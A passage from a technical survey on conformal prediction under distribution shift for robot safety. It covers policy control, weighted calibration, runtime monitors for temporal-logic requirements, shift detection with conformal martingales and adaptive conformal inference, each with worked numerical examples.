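The new policy may be too risky as it stands, so Prinster and colleagues look for a compromise between the two. They cap the likelihood ratio at a number β and rescale:

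capped probability of action a ∝ min(π_new(a), β × π_safe(a)).

A small enough β gives the safe policy, and a very large one gives the new policy. To follow the capped policy without calculating the rescaling, the robot draws an action from the new policy, keeps it with probability min(1, β × π_safe/π_new), and otherwise draws again.

To choose β, they start with the smallest value and compute the weighted failure rate of the old runs. They add one imaginary run that has the largest possible weight and the worst possible outcome, because the next run's outcome is unknown. They then raise β, stopping before this adjusted rate exceeds α.

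Suppose the safe policy's 200 calibration runs include 180 slow ones with two failures and 20 fast ones with three, and α = 0.05. The adjusted rate reaches 5 percent at β = 0.53, where the robot drives fast in 21 percent of runs, compared with 10 percent under the safe policy and 80 percent under the new one. The weighted failure rate is 4 percent without the imaginary run, which adds the other percentage point.

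It might seem simpler to estimate the failure rate of every candidate and pick the boldest one that looks acceptable. But this favours candidates whose estimates happen to be too low. Searching upwards and stopping at the first violation reduces the bias without removing it, and the theorem has a term for what is left:

expected loss ≤ α + max(α, B − α) × ε.

Here B is the largest possible loss, and ε is the average relative change in β when one run in the data is swapped for another. With α = 0.05, B = 1 and ε = 0.02, the bound is 6.9 percent. The cap can be quite sensitive to a single run. In the warehouse example, turning one of the three fast failures into a success would raise β from 0.53 to 0.80.

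The theorem bounds the loss of the next action only on average over situations and calibration sets, not the risk of a particular action in a particular situation. It is also of little use for controllers like those in the earlier sections, most of which compute a single command for each state. If two such controllers differ in a given state, the new one's command has probability zero under the old one, so there is no ratio to cap. The method suits policies that choose at random, such as language models.

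None of the experiments involved a physical robot. In one, a learner chose which records to add to its own training data and was allowed to break an artificial constraint in at most 20 percent of its choices. Policy control kept it within that limit on all three datasets. Its prediction error still fell, sometimes below that of an unrestricted learner, perhaps because it wasted fewer choices.

In another experiment, a small language model proposed sequences of 32 symbols in a simulated version of protein design. Without control, more than 80 percent of its proposals soon broke the rules. Control let the engineer set that rate, and the model found slightly better sequences at some settings. But those settings allowed more than 60 percent of proposals to break the rules, which would be unacceptable for a vehicle. In a third experiment, on a two-dimensional search problem with a 40 percent limit,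 the controlled method stayed well below the limit, while the standard method exceeded it at all three settings tested.

These experiments ran for many rounds, with each round's policy depending on earlier data. Computing the exact weights therefore requires summing over every possible ordering of the data, which is far too slow. Prinster and colleagues instead treated the old data as draws from a mixture of the past policies and estimated the largest weight from samples, but the theorem covers only the exact weights.

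### What uneven weights cost

A few heavily weighted runs can dominate the threshold. The effective sample size from the fault example, (Σw)²/Σw², measures how concentrated the weights are. For 100 runs of equal weight, it is 100. If 90 runs have weight 0.5 and ten have weight 5.5, the total weight is still 100, but the effective sample size is 31. If 99 runs have weight 0.5 and one has weight 50.5, the effective sample size is less than four.

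Pournaderi (2026) shows in *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* how this affects calibration-conditional coverage. When the weights are scaled to average 1, the spread of that coverage depends on the average squared weight. If the weights are also unrelated to the scores, the standard deviation is multiplied by the square root of the average squared weight. In the 90-and-ten example, the average squared weight is 3.25, so a standard deviation of 3 percentage points becomes 5.4.

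The error shrinks like 1/√n exactly when the average squared weight is finite, no matter how large the largest weight is. When that average is infinite, the error shrinks more slowly. In one case covered by Pournaderi's theorem, halving the error takes about eight times as much data instead of four times. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) proves that the basic data requirement is intrinsic to the shift, so a better method would not avoid it.

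The loss of effective sample size is serious for robots that make many random choices in a run. The likelihood ratio of a whole run is the product of the ratios at each step. This product fully accounts for closed-loop shift, because the probabilities of the machine's response to each action are the same under both policies and cancel. But if the average squared ratio is 1.05 at each step, the average squared ratio for a 100-step run is 1.05¹⁰⁰, or about 131. A thousand calibration runs then have an effective sample size of about eight.

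The new case's own weight can also make the threshold infinite, because the formula treats its unknown score as infinitely large. If the calibration weights add up to 100 and α = 0.1, this happens once the new case's weight exceeds about 11.1, since it then makes up more than a tenth of the total weight. A robot in a type of aisle 12 times as common in deployment as in calibration would get no finite error bound.

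*Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* (2026) proposes clipping the weights as one remedy. Suppose a rare type of aisle accounts for 0.01 percent of calibration runs and 1 percent of deployment runs, so its weight is 100. Clipping that weight at 10 cuts the average squared weight from about 2 to about 1. In effect, the engineer calibrates for a deployment in which these aisles make up 0.1 percent of runs. This lowers coverage by at most 0.9 percentage points, which is usually acceptable unless the rare aisles are the dangerous ones.

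### Weights estimated from samples

When the surroundings change, the likelihood ratio is unknown, so the engineer has to estimate it. This requires a sample of deployment inputs, such as camera images, but not the true errors, so it can take much less work than recalibrating.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift*, apply reweighting to rules that classify a system's trajectories. They describe each trajectory by p numbers and measure its distance to its k-th nearest neighbour in the training data and in the deployment data. The estimated weight is the training distance divided by the deployment distance, raised to the power p. If the deployment neighbour is half as far away as the training neighbour and p = 3, the weight is 8. The power also magnifies errors, so with p = 10, overestimating the ratio of distances by 10 percent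 multiplies the weight by about 2.6. They clip the weights to keep them stable.

Errors in the estimated weights calibrate the threshold to the wrong deployment distribution. Suppose an engineer estimates that a third of deployment runs will be at night, but the true share is half. If the weighted threshold misses 4 percent of day runs and 22 percent of night runs, it misses 10 percent of runs in the estimated mix but 13 percent in the true mix. In general, marginal coverage falls by at most the total variation distance between the true deployment distribution and the one that the estimated weights imply, which is 17 points here. Lei and Candès proved a bound of this kind in 2021.

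Estimating the weights can make coverage vary less than using the true weights. Pournaderi shows this for large samples when the engineer has the right formula for the ratio and fits its parameters partly on the calibration inputs. The fitted weights partly correct for chance variation in that particular sample. But an engineer working with camera images is unlikely to be able to write down the right formula.

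### Where calibration has no data

All these methods require overlap, meaning that anything with a positive probability in deployment must also have a positive probability in calibration (Angelopoulos and colleagues).

Suppose the warehouse has a cold store that the robot never entered during calibration. The camera's error there might be 5 centimetres, or the lens might fog up and make it 5 metres. The calibration data would be the same in both cases, so any given weighting scheme would produce the same threshold.

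If the cold store accounts for 4 percent of deployment runs and α is 10 percent, the engineer can count all those runs as failures and calibrate the rest at 6.25 percent. If it accounts for more than 10 percent, no finite threshold can ensure that the guarantee holds, because errors there could exceed any threshold the engineer sets.

Policy control automatically stays within this limit, because the capped policy gives probability zero, at every β, to any action the safe policy never takes. The robot can therefore change how often it takes familiar actions, but it can't try entirely new ones.

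### Planning beyond the training data

In *Safety Beyond the Training Data*, Srinivasan, Leeman and Chou (2026) let simulated robots cross regions with no data. They replace the overlap assumption with the assumption that a learned dynamics model's errors change gradually from place to place.

Their controller uses the model to plan 15 steps ahead, and it needs an error bound at every planned step. A second neural network predicts a covariance matrix Σ, which describes the likely size and direction of the model's errors at the planned state and command. If e is the model's error in a calibration example, the nonconformity score is

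s = √(eᵀ Σ⁻¹ e).

The resulting bound is an ellipsoid around the predicted next state. If the model mostly misjudges how far a car travels, the ellipsoid is long in the direction of travel and narrow across it.

This score divides every calibration error by the same Σ, the one predicted for the planned step, instead of the Σ predicted for each example. If the network doubles its predicted errors in an unfamiliar region, all the scores halve, so the threshold halves and the ellipsoid stays the same size. Σ therefore sets only the ellipsoid's shape, and the weights have to adjust its size for unfamiliar regions.

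Each calibration example has weight ρ^distance, where distance is measured from the example to the planned state and command. The planned step itself has weight 1. At a distance of 10 units, the weight is 0.74 for ρ = 0.97 and 0.11 for ρ = 0.8. Because these weights are not likelihood ratios, they don't restore the guarantee. Under Barber and colleagues' theory, coverage can still fall by up to a weighted average of total variation distances.

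Srinivasan and colleagues bound this loss by assuming that the score distribution changes by at most a fixed amount in total variation per unit of distance. If that amount is 0.001 and the average distance is 10, the bound on the loss is 2 percentage points per step, or 30 over the plan, three times the intended failure rate of 10 percent.

The assumption also fits their setting badly. They treat the true dynamics as deterministic, so the model's error at a given state and command is a fixed number. Two different fixed numbers have a total variation distance of 1, however close they are. The experiments are therefore better evidence for the method than the theorem is.

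#### From ellipsoids to a tube

An error at one step affects later steps, so the controller plans its corrections along with its path, using a technique called system level synthesis. Suppose the model's error is at most 5 centimetres per step and the planned corrections halve any existing deviation at each step. The deviation is then at most 5 centimetres after one step, 7.5 after two and 8.75 after three, and it never exceeds 10. These limits form a *tube* of reachable states around the planned path. Without corrections, the deviation could reach 75 centimetres after 15 steps.

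The planner then tightens every constraint by the distance the tube extends from the planned path, just as the warehouse robot adds its error bound to its required distance from the shelves. In the full method, the ellipsoids vary along the path, and the computer optimises the path and the corrections together.

If every error stays inside its ellipsoid, the true path stays inside the tube. With α = 0.1/15 at each step, a union bound gives a failure rate of at most 10 percent for one plan, before any loss from the shift. But the controller replans after every step, and the permitted failure rates add up to 100 percent after 150 steps. The proof also assumes that the calibration data are independent of the states the robot visits, but the planner uses those data to choose its path. The software omits a correction for treating the dynamics as locally linear.

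#### Results on a car and a quadcopter

Srinivasan and colleagues compared the method with a plain controller that ignored model error and with a version that used balls instead of ellipsoids. The table shows how many of ten runs succeeded.

| System | Plain controller | Balls | Ellipsoids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car in a familiar region | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Car crossing an unfamiliar region with altered steering and friction | 8 | 9 | 10 |
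| Quadcopter passing an unfamiliar shell around an obstacle | 4 | not reported | 8 |

In the familiar region, the model's error stayed inside the ellipsoid more than 99.33 percent of the time, as intended. The safety differences for the car are too small to support strong conclusions. If the plain and ellipsoid controllers were equally good, two failures in 20 runs would both occur with the plain controller about a quarter of the time. The quadcopter result is more convincing, although one of its two failures was a numerical breakdown without a collision. Each quadcopter plan took 222 milliseconds to compute on a laptop, more than four times the 50-millisecond time step.

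Another experiment tested coverage directly. The car's training data came from two strips on either side of the region it had to cross. Inside that region, an extra steering force pulled the car towards the obstacle. The force switched on abruptly at the edge, so errors did not change gradually there. At first the model's errors fell outside the ellipsoid. They moved back inside as the car added its own measurements to the calibration set, and did so faster when the original set was smaller.

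This happened because the distant calibration data together outweighed the local data. Judging by the ranges that Srinivasan and colleagues sampled, a typical calibration example was about 14 units away from the car, and at ρ = 0.97 it still had about two thirds of the weight of a measurement taken at the car's location. With 2,250 such examples, the car had to record roughly nine large errors before the threshold rose to include them, and with 4,250 it had to record about 18.

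A smaller ρ would give local measurements more influence but could leave the car with no bound at the start. At α = 0.1/15, a finite threshold requires calibration weights totaling at least 149. With ρ = 0.8, the 2,250 weights would have totaled only about 120.

Srinivasan and colleagues also tried making the planner favor paths near its calibration data. When the unfamiliar region was a circle that could be avoided, the car took a longer route and mostly stayed outside it. The average prediction error fell by a factor of eight, whereas the ellipsoids alone had left it unchanged.

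## Safety monitors with a fixed allowance for distribution shift

Reweighting requires knowing how deployment differs from calibration. An engineer who knows only that the difference is small can instead assume an upper limit on it and raise the conformal threshold enough to cover the worst shift within that limit. *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues, 2023) applies this approach to monitors that predict during a run whether a system will meet a written safety requirement. The calibration runs can come from a simulator, and the monitor should remain valid on the real machine if the shift stays within the assumed limit.

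### A safety requirement with a margin

Zhao and colleagues write requirements in *signal temporal logic* (STL), a language for properties of quantities that change over time. Suppose a robot must stay at least 2 metres from an obstacle for the next 5 seconds. In STL this is

G[0,5] (distance − 2 ≥ 0),

where G means "always" and the brackets give the time interval. Every run then has a *robustness* value, which is positive if the run meets the requirement with room to spare and negative if it violates it. For "always", the robustness is the smallest margin over the interval. A robot that never comes closer than 2.7 metres has a robustness of 0.7, and one that comes within 1.6 metres has a robustness of −0.4.

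For "eventually", the robustness is the largest margin, because the condition only has to hold at one moment. "And" takes the smaller of two values, and "or" takes the larger. Suppose the robot must also come within 1 metre of a charger during the 5 seconds, and its closest approach is 0.8 metres. The charger requirement then has a robustness of 0.2. If the robot stays 2.7 metres from the obstacle, its overall robustness is the smaller value, 0.2.

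### Direct and indirect monitors

A trajectory predictor, such as a recurrent neural network, forecasts the rest of the run from what has happened so far. The monitor uses this forecast to compute a lower bound on the true robustness.

The *direct* monitor calibrates the error in the robustness itself. The nonconformity score of a calibration run is its predicted robustness minus its true robustness, so the score is large when the forecast was too optimistic. If C is the conformal threshold of these scores, then without distribution shift

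P(true robustness ≥ predicted robustness − C) ≥ 1−α.

Suppose the forecast predicts that the robot will pass the obstacle at 2.9 metres, and C is 0.5. The lower bound is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, so the monitor reports that the robot will stay far enough from the obstacle. If the bound were negative, the monitor would warn of a possible violation but not indicate when or why it might happen.

The *indirect* monitor supplies that information by calibrating the errors in the predicted states. To score each run, it divides the position error at each time by a typical error for that time and takes the largest result. Suppose the predicted distances over the next five seconds are 3.5, 3.2, 3.0, 2.9 and 3.1 metres, and the error bounds grow from 0.2 to 1.0 metres in steps of 0.2. Subtracting the bounds gives worst-case distances of 3.3, 2.8, 2.4, 2.1 and 2.1 metres. The lower bound on robustness is therefore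 0.1, and the last two seconds are critical. This bound is lower than the direct monitor's because it allows for position errors that are as large as their bounds permit and directly towards the obstacle.

A second version of the indirect monitor calibrates the error in each condition, here the distance to the obstacle, instead of the error in position. A position error sideways around the obstacle then adds little, because it barely changes that distance. Both versions need a formula without negations, so that lowering any one margin can never raise the overall robustness.

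Zhao and colleagues write that whenever the lower bound is positive, the system meets its requirement with probability at least 1−α. This is too strong if read as a claim about only the runs with a positive bound, because the errors can be concentrated in those runs, as with the taxiing shield. If α is 0.2 and the bound is positive in half of all runs, up to 40 percent of that half could still violate the requirement. The guarantee also applies to one preset moment in the run, so a monitor that reports repeatedly needs a stricter threshold for the guarantee to cover all its reports.

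### The enlarged threshold

If the total variation distance between the calibration and deployment scores is at most ε, coverage falls by at most ε, so the engineer can calibrate at a failure rate of α−ε and still meet the target in deployment. The threshold is the k-th smallest of the n calibration scores, with

k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α+ε)⌉.

With α = 0.2 and ε = 0.142, the level rises from 0.8 to 0.942. For 2,000 calibration runs, this moves the threshold from the 1,601st smallest score to the 1,885th.

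With α = 0.1 and the same ε, the level would be 1.042, so no finite threshold would exist, however much data the engineer collected. A shift of this size could cause arbitrarily large errors in 14.2 percent of runs, more than the permitted 10 percent.

When ε is smaller than α, a finite threshold needs

n ≥ (1−α+ε)/(α−ε).

At α = 0.2, this is 17 runs for ε = 0.142, but 99 for ε = 0.19 and 999 for ε = 0.199.

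The allowance makes union bounds especially restrictive. An earlier version of the indirect monitor calibrated each of H future steps at a failure rate of α/H, so it could tolerate only shifts smaller than α/H. For a 13-step forecast with α = 0.2, that limit is about 0.015. Scoring each run by its largest normalised error removes the division by H, so the monitor can tolerate any shift below 0.2.

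### Other measures of the shift

*Robust Validation* (Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) introduced the method, which works for a family of distances called *f-divergences*. If P is the calibration distribution, Q the deployment distribution and r the likelihood ratio of Q to P, the f-divergence is the average of f(r) under P, where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Choosing f(r) = ½|r−1| gives the total variation distance, and f(r) = r log r gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence.

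Suppose a fixed threshold has coverage β in calibration. The lowest coverage it could have in deployment is

g(β) = the smallest z in [0,1] for which β f(z/β) + (1−β) f((1−z)/(1−β)) ≤ ε.

The left side of the inequality is the divergence between two yes-or-no distributions, one with coverage z and the other with coverage β. To guarantee coverage of 1−α in deployment, the engineer finds β\*, the largest β for which g(β) ≤ 1−α, and uses the score at position k = ⌈(n+1)β\*⌉ as the threshold. The threshold is finite only if β\* is below 1 and there are at least β\*/(1−β\*) calibration runs. For total variation, g(β) = max(β−ε, 0), which gives the formula above.

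The choice of divergence can determine whether a finite threshold exists. If α is 0.1 and the KL divergence is at most 0.04, then β\* is about 0.964, and 27 calibration runs are enough for a finite threshold. But a KL divergence of 0.04 allows a total variation distance of up to 0.141, and at that distance the total variation formula gives no finite threshold.

The KL bound achieves this by assuming more. KL divergence is infinite if deployment can produce anything that has zero probability in calibration, so a finite bound assumes the same overlap as reweighting. An engineer worried about fog that never occurred in calibration can't use a KL bound on whole runs, but can use total variation if fog is rare enough.

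### From whole runs to scores

Zhao and colleagues' theorems assume a bound on the shift between whole runs, although the threshold needs only a bound on the shift between scores. The first bound implies the second because the score is a function of the run once the predictor and the requirement are fixed. Every event about scores, such as "the score is above 0.5", is therefore also an event about runs, so the total variation distance between scores can't be larger than the distance between runs. This rule, known as the data processing inequality, also holds for other f-divergences.

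The bound on whole runs can be far larger than necessary, as in Zhao and colleagues' first example. A simulated F-16 has to stay at least 60 feet above the ground for 105 time steps. The researchers took one simulated flight and added independent random noise to the height at every step, with a standard deviation of 3 feet in calibration and 3.5 feet in deployment. The total variation distance is only about 0.07 for a single height reading, but it is about 0.74 for whole runs, because the noise level is much easier to tell from all 106 readings. With that allowance, the threshold would be infinite for any target failure rate below 74 percent.

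The experiments instead use the distance between scores, estimated to be no more than 0.142. This makes the method practical, but the smaller allowance applies only to the predictor and requirement that produced those scores. An engineer who replaces either must estimate the distance again.

### Tests on an aircraft, a robot arm and drones

For the F-16, Zhao and colleagues trained a recurrent network on 500 runs to forecast the last five steps. They repeated the test 50 times, each time using 2,000 calibration runs and 100 test runs that had the larger noise. The direct monitor reached the target of 80 percent coverage only with the enlarged threshold. The indirect monitors also reached it with the ordinary threshold, because their worst-case calculation was already conservative enough.

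The second test used a simulated Franka robot arm that picks up a small box, shows it to a human inspector and puts it down at a target. The arm must stay below a speed limit while the box is near the inspector. In calibration, the box started at a random point in a square with 20-centimetre sides. In deployment, the square moved by 1 centimetre in each direction. With 1,500 calibration runs, 200 test runs and 50 repetitions, the indirect monitors again exceeded the 80 percent target. Zhao and colleagues left out runs in which the arm failed to place the box, so the test doesn't cover a shift that causes more failed grasps.

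*Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) extends the monitors to groups of robots. It uses spatio-temporal reach and escape logic, which adds terms such as "somewhere within a given distance in the network". In a simulated swarm, one drone had to avoid obstacles, reach a goal and stay in contact with an observer on the ground. Only drones below 50 metres could communicate with the observer, so the monitored drone always had to be below that height or within 6 seconds' communication time of a drone that was. The robustness of the contact requirement depends on the best-placed drone within reach.

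The experiments used swarms of 5, 7 and 10 drones, with 500 calibration runs and 100 test runs in each of 50 repetitions. The drones' reference speed was 6 in calibration and 5.9 in deployment. This change shifted the scores by an estimated 0.077 to 0.145 for the swarm requirement, and by an estimated 0.172 for a simpler requirement on one drone. In the five-drone test, the direct monitor fell short of 80 percent coverage with the ordinary threshold but reached it with the enlarged one.

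The direct monitor was also the fastest during operation. For ten drones it took 0.09 seconds per run, compared with 0.19 seconds for the indirect monitor that calibrates each condition and 7.8 seconds for the one that calibrates positions. The last is slow because it searches for the worst possible position at every step.

With a 70 percent target and ε = 0.217, the direct monitor had coverage of 78 percent using a recurrent network as the predictor, 69 percent using a convolutional network and 87 percent using a transformer. The 69 percent is well within sampling error of the target for 100 test runs. The transformer made the largest errors, so its high coverage came from bounds that were too loose to be informative about individual runs. Both indirect monitors had 100 percent coverage with all three predictors, a sign of how conservative they are.

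### Reachable sets under shift

Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh (2024), in *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift*, give exact coverage figures for both kinds of threshold. They compute a set that should contain a whole run, using only a simulator whose equations they treat as unknown. A neural network learns to predict each run from its starting state, and a verifier computes a set that contains all the network's predictions. They enlarge this set by a conformal threshold on the network's largest scaled error. To keep the threshold small, they train the network to reduce a high quantile of its errors instead of the average squared error.

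The shift came from increasing the random noise in the system. The robust threshold used an allowance ε set slightly above the actual shift. Coverage is the share of 300,000 shifted runs whose score stayed within the threshold.

| System | Target coverage | Allowance ε | Estimated shift | Ordinary threshold | Robust threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter, noise variance 1.8 times as large | 80% | 0.150 | 0.1445 | 70.86% | 88.58% |
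| Quadcopter, noise variance 2.2 times as large | 70% | 0.250 | 0.2395 | 49.64% | 80.50% |
| Unstable oscillator | 77% | 0.225 | 0.2085 | 55.73% | 95.87% |

The ordinary threshold fell short of its target by 9 to 21 points, and the robust threshold exceeded it by 9 to 19. For the oscillator, the ordinary threshold lost about 21 points, roughly the most that a shift of 0.2085 can cause. The robust threshold, calibrated at 99.5 percent, lost less than 4. The extra noise pushed many scores past a threshold near the middle of the distribution but few past one far out in the tail. The formula subtracts the full ε at every level, so it overstates the loss in the tail.

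The enlarged sets also depend on how tight the verifier is. For the quadcopter, the robust and ordinary thresholds both gave sets that contained all 10,000 test runs, because the verifier's set was already too large. For the oscillator, the set contained 95.91 percent of runs with the robust threshold and only 56.52 percent with the ordinary one.

Total variation measures how much probability moves but not how far. That explains both the excess coverage and the large shifts from a small change in drone speed. *When Environments Shift* describes an alternative based on the Lévy–Prokhorov distance, which lets every score move by a limited amount and a small share of scores move anywhere. The limited movement adds a fixed amount to the threshold, and only the small share raises the quantile level. This suits a machine whose errors all grow slightly, but the engineer has to justify two limits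 instead of one.

### A throttle controller under stress

Later work put such monitors inside the control loop. In *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control*, Beirami and Islam (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a controller that sets the throttle of a simulated F-16. The requirement was to keep the airspeed close to a commanded value during the last seconds of each run. Their conformal shield uses a linear model to predict the next airspeed, adds a conformal error interval and calculates the worst-case robustness up to six steps ahead. It allows a throttle setting only if that robustness is positive. If no setting qualifies, it picks the one with the highest robustness.

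The controller was tested without retraining under increasingly difficult conditions. The hardest test combined a different aerodynamic model, a throttle limit, sensor noise, delays and a sudden change in the commanded speed. The controller met the requirement in 12 of 20 runs without a shield, 15 with a simple limit on how fast the throttle could change, and 19 with the conformal shield. The conformal shield's improvement over no shield is unlikely to be due to chance. The difference between the two shields is less certain, since two equally good shields would differ by at least this much in nearly a fifth of such tests.

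Beirami and Islam conclude that the shield provides a strong probabilistic guarantee under distribution shift, but their experiment doesn't support this. They calibrated under normal conditions with α = 0.30, and their procedure enlarges the threshold for shift only "if desired". They don't report an ε. Even if they did, α = 0.30 could cover only a shift below 0.30, and a different aerodynamic model could easily cause a larger one. The interval also covers single predictions, not whole runs, and the calibration runs came from the controller without the shield. The 19 successes are evidence that the shield's cautious choice of throttle helps.

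### Where the allowance comes from

All these methods require ε to be known before deployment, which is an obvious objection to them. To estimate ε in their experiments, Zhao and colleagues collect runs from both distributions and compute each run's score. They then fit a smooth density curve to each group of scores and take half the area between the two curves. They repeat this for all three kinds of score and use the largest result. The arm estimates used 800 runs from each distribution, and the F-16 estimate used 1,000. The deployment sample for the drones had 500 runs. Hashemi and colleagues used 300,000 simulated runs.

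An engineer with 800 deployment runs could calibrate on them directly and drop the allowance. At α = 0.2, coverage would vary between calibration sets with a standard deviation of only 1.4 percentage points. The estimates of ε also include no safety margin, and smoothing the curves can hide a narrow cluster of large errors. Even for the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which is easier to estimate, 800 deployment runs give a one-sided margin of error of about 0.04 at 95 percent confidence. That is almost as large as the shift of 0.051 estimated for the direct monitor on the arm.

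Zhao and colleagues use the estimates only to validate the method, and describe ε as a tuning parameter, like the bounds on model error that engineers assume in robust control. Lindemann and colleagues make the same comparison. The comparison is fair, but engineers can often derive a bound on model error from physical tolerances, such as the range of possible masses. A total variation distance rarely has such a direct physical meaning.

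Sometimes the shift can be bounded without any deployment runs, as in the arm experiment. The two squares of starting positions overlap by 90.25 percent and the simulator is otherwise the same, so the total variation distance between whole runs is exactly 0.0975, apart from the effect of leaving out failed placements. By the data processing inequality, the distance between the score distributions can't be larger than that, whatever the predictor or requirement. With α = 0.2, the engineer could therefore calibrate at a level of 0.8975. The KL divergence for the same shift is infinite, because some of the new starting positions lie outside the old square.

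Data from earlier deployments can also help set the allowance. Cauchois and colleagues treat estimating the expected future shift as an essential part of their method, and prove that their estimators are consistent, meaning they approach the right value as the data grow. An operator who has installed a robot in many warehouses could measure how far the scores shifted at each and use a high value from those measurements as the allowance for the next. This works if the next warehouse differs from the calibration data in much the same way as the earlier ones did.

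An engineer can also reduce how much of the shift the allowance must cover. *Robust Validation* uses one limit for every kind of shift, but *Not all distributional shifts are equal* (2024) separates covariate shift from changes in the relation between inputs and answers. Weights can correct the covariate shift, so the allowance only has to cover the rest. Wang and colleagues estimate weights for their temporal-logic rules instead of fixing ε, and they also use a small deployment dataset to adjust the rules.

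When none of this is possible, the formula can still be used to calculate how much coverage an already calibrated set guarantees at each size of shift. Hashemi and colleagues calibrated one quadcopter set at 95 percent, which guarantees 80 percent coverage if the shift is at most 0.15 and 70 percent if it is at most 0.25. The engineer can publish the guarantees for all shift sizes before deployment without claiming to know which shift will occur. A monitor that adapts its threshold during operation avoids choosing ε, but it has to observe its true errors as it runs.

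## Detecting shift and recalibrating during operation

An allowance for shift that is fixed before deployment gives no warning when the real shift exceeds it. A robot that keeps computing scores after deployment can raise an alarm when they stop resembling the calibration scores. If it can also measure its true errors, it can adjust its threshold as it measures them.

### Testing one new run

The *conformal p-value* of a new run measures how unusual its score is:

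p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as large as the new one) / (n+1).

Suppose the warehouse robot has 99 calibration runs, and in three of them the largest error was at least as large as in the new run. Then p = (1+3)/100 = 0.04. By the rank argument, a p-value of 0.04 or less occurs at most 4 percent of the time when the 100 runs are exchangeable. If the alarm goes off whenever p ≤ α, the probability of a false alarm is therefore at most α. This happens exactly when the new run's score exceeds the conformal threshold, but the p-value also shows how extreme the run is.

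The 1 in the numerator counts the new run. Cai and Koutsoukos (2023), in *Real-time detection of deception attacks in cyber-physical systems*, leave it out and use the plain fraction of calibration scores that are at least as large as the new run's score. With 99 calibration runs, the new run has the largest score 1 percent of the time, and the plain fraction is then zero. An alarm meant to have a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent would therefore have a rate of 1 percent, ten times too high.

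Cai and Koutsoukos's detector is designed to detect tampering with a vehicle's sensor or control signals. In one simulated attack, a car with automatic emergency braking approaches an obstacle while the attacker replays images recorded earlier. Every replayed image is genuine, so a detector that examines one image at a time would miss the attack. They train a network on normal driving to predict the camera image several steps ahead, then score the difference between its predictions and the actual image. The detector caught three of the four replay attacks. They also tested it on simulated car racing and on data from a water treatment testbed, and in most experiments the false-alarm and missed-attack rates were both below 10 percent. The calibration data come from normal operation, rather than from faults as for the taxiing aircraft, so the guarantee limits only false alarms.

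### Testing again and again

A robot that tests every image from a camera delivering ten images a second runs 600 tests a minute. If each test has a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, the robot gets six false alarms a minute on average. Waiting for three alarms in a row may help little, because errors in successive images are related, and three false alarms in a row may be almost as common as one. If the false alarms were independent, the probability of three in a row would be one in a million.

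A *conformal martingale* combines the evidence by betting against the hypothesis that the runs are exchangeable. It works like a gambler who starts with one unit of money and stakes all of it on every test. A p-value of p multiplies the money by 1/(2√p), so a p-value of 0.04 multiplies it by 2.5 and one of 0.64 multiplies it by 0.625. Without a shift, the p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the multiplier averages 1 and the gambler can't expect to gain. The detector raises an alarm when the money reaches 100 units.

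If the gambler stops on reaching 100 units, the expected holding is still at most 1. It is also at least 100 times the probability of ever reaching 100, so the probability of a false alarm is at most 1 percent, however long the testing goes on.

This argument holds only if each p-value is uniformly distributed whatever the earlier ones were. For exchangeable runs, an engineer can ensure this by ranking each new run among all the runs so far and then adding it to the comparison set. A fixed calibration set doesn't work, because an unlucky one repeatedly produces small p-values. Betting on successive images doesn't work either, because ten images with the same glare and p = 0.04 would multiply the money by more than 9,000. The robot should therefore place one bet per run, based on the run's largest error.

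The detector reacts more slowly to a shift that follows a long normal period. Six runs in a row with p = 0.04 take the gambler from 1 unit to over 100. But the money typically shrinks by almost a fifth per run while nothing is wrong, so after 50 normal runs it would take about 16 runs with p = 0.04 to reach 100. The usual remedy is to top the money up to 1 whenever it falls below that. The detector then has no lifetime limit on false alarms, but at least 100 runs pass on average before one occurs.

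### Harmless alarms and silent failures

An alarm is evidence that the new scores and the calibration scores are not exchangeable. A p-value of 0.04 does not mean a 96 percent probability of shift, and even a shift that has definitely occurred may be harmless.

Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, show that a controller can stay safe in conditions unlike its training data. They used a small neural network that balances a pole on a moving cart, varied gravity and the pole's length and mass, and simulated 100 runs for each setting. In many settings the movements became very unlikely under the training distribution, yet the pole stayed up with plenty of margin. An alarm triggered by unfamiliar inputs would have stopped a controller that was working well.

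The opposite failure is more dangerous. Suppose the warehouse robot judges its distance from a shelf by the apparent size of the markings, and new shelves arrive with the same markings printed 10 percent smaller. The robot now overestimates every distance, so it steers closer until the markings look their usual size. Its images are then the same as before, but it is 10 percent closer to the shelves than it estimates. No test on the images alone can detect this, but a laser measurement of the true distance would.

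### Adjusting the threshold after every error

If the robot does learn its true errors during operation, it can correct the threshold instead of only raising an alarm. *Adaptive conformal inference*, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced in 2021, replaces the fixed α with a level αₜ that changes at every step t:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ).

Here errₜ is 1 if the error at step t exceeded the threshold (a miss) and 0 otherwise, and γ is a step size. The threshold at each step is the 1−αₜ quantile of the scores observed so far, or of a recent window of them. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.05, a miss lowers αₜ by 0.045, which raises the threshold. Each step without a miss raises αₜ by 0.005, so nine such steps cancel one miss.

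The guarantee follows by adding up the updates. After m steps,

αₘ₊₁ = α₁ + γ(mα − number of misses),

and therefore

miss rate − α = (α₁ − αₘ₊₁)/(mγ).

The level αₜ can't wander far. Once it reaches zero or less, the rule makes the threshold infinite, so no miss can occur and αₜ rises again. Once it reaches 1, the rule counts every outcome as a miss, and αₜ falls. It therefore stays between −γ and 1+γ, which gives

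|miss rate − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1−α₁) + γ)/(mγ).

For γ = 0.05, 1,000 steps and a starting level of 0.1, the right-hand side is 0.95/50 = 0.019, so the miss rate is within about 0.02 of the target. The limit is tighter for too many misses, which is the dangerous case, than for too few. The level can end at most 0.145 below its start, so there can be no more than 102 misses in 1,000 steps.

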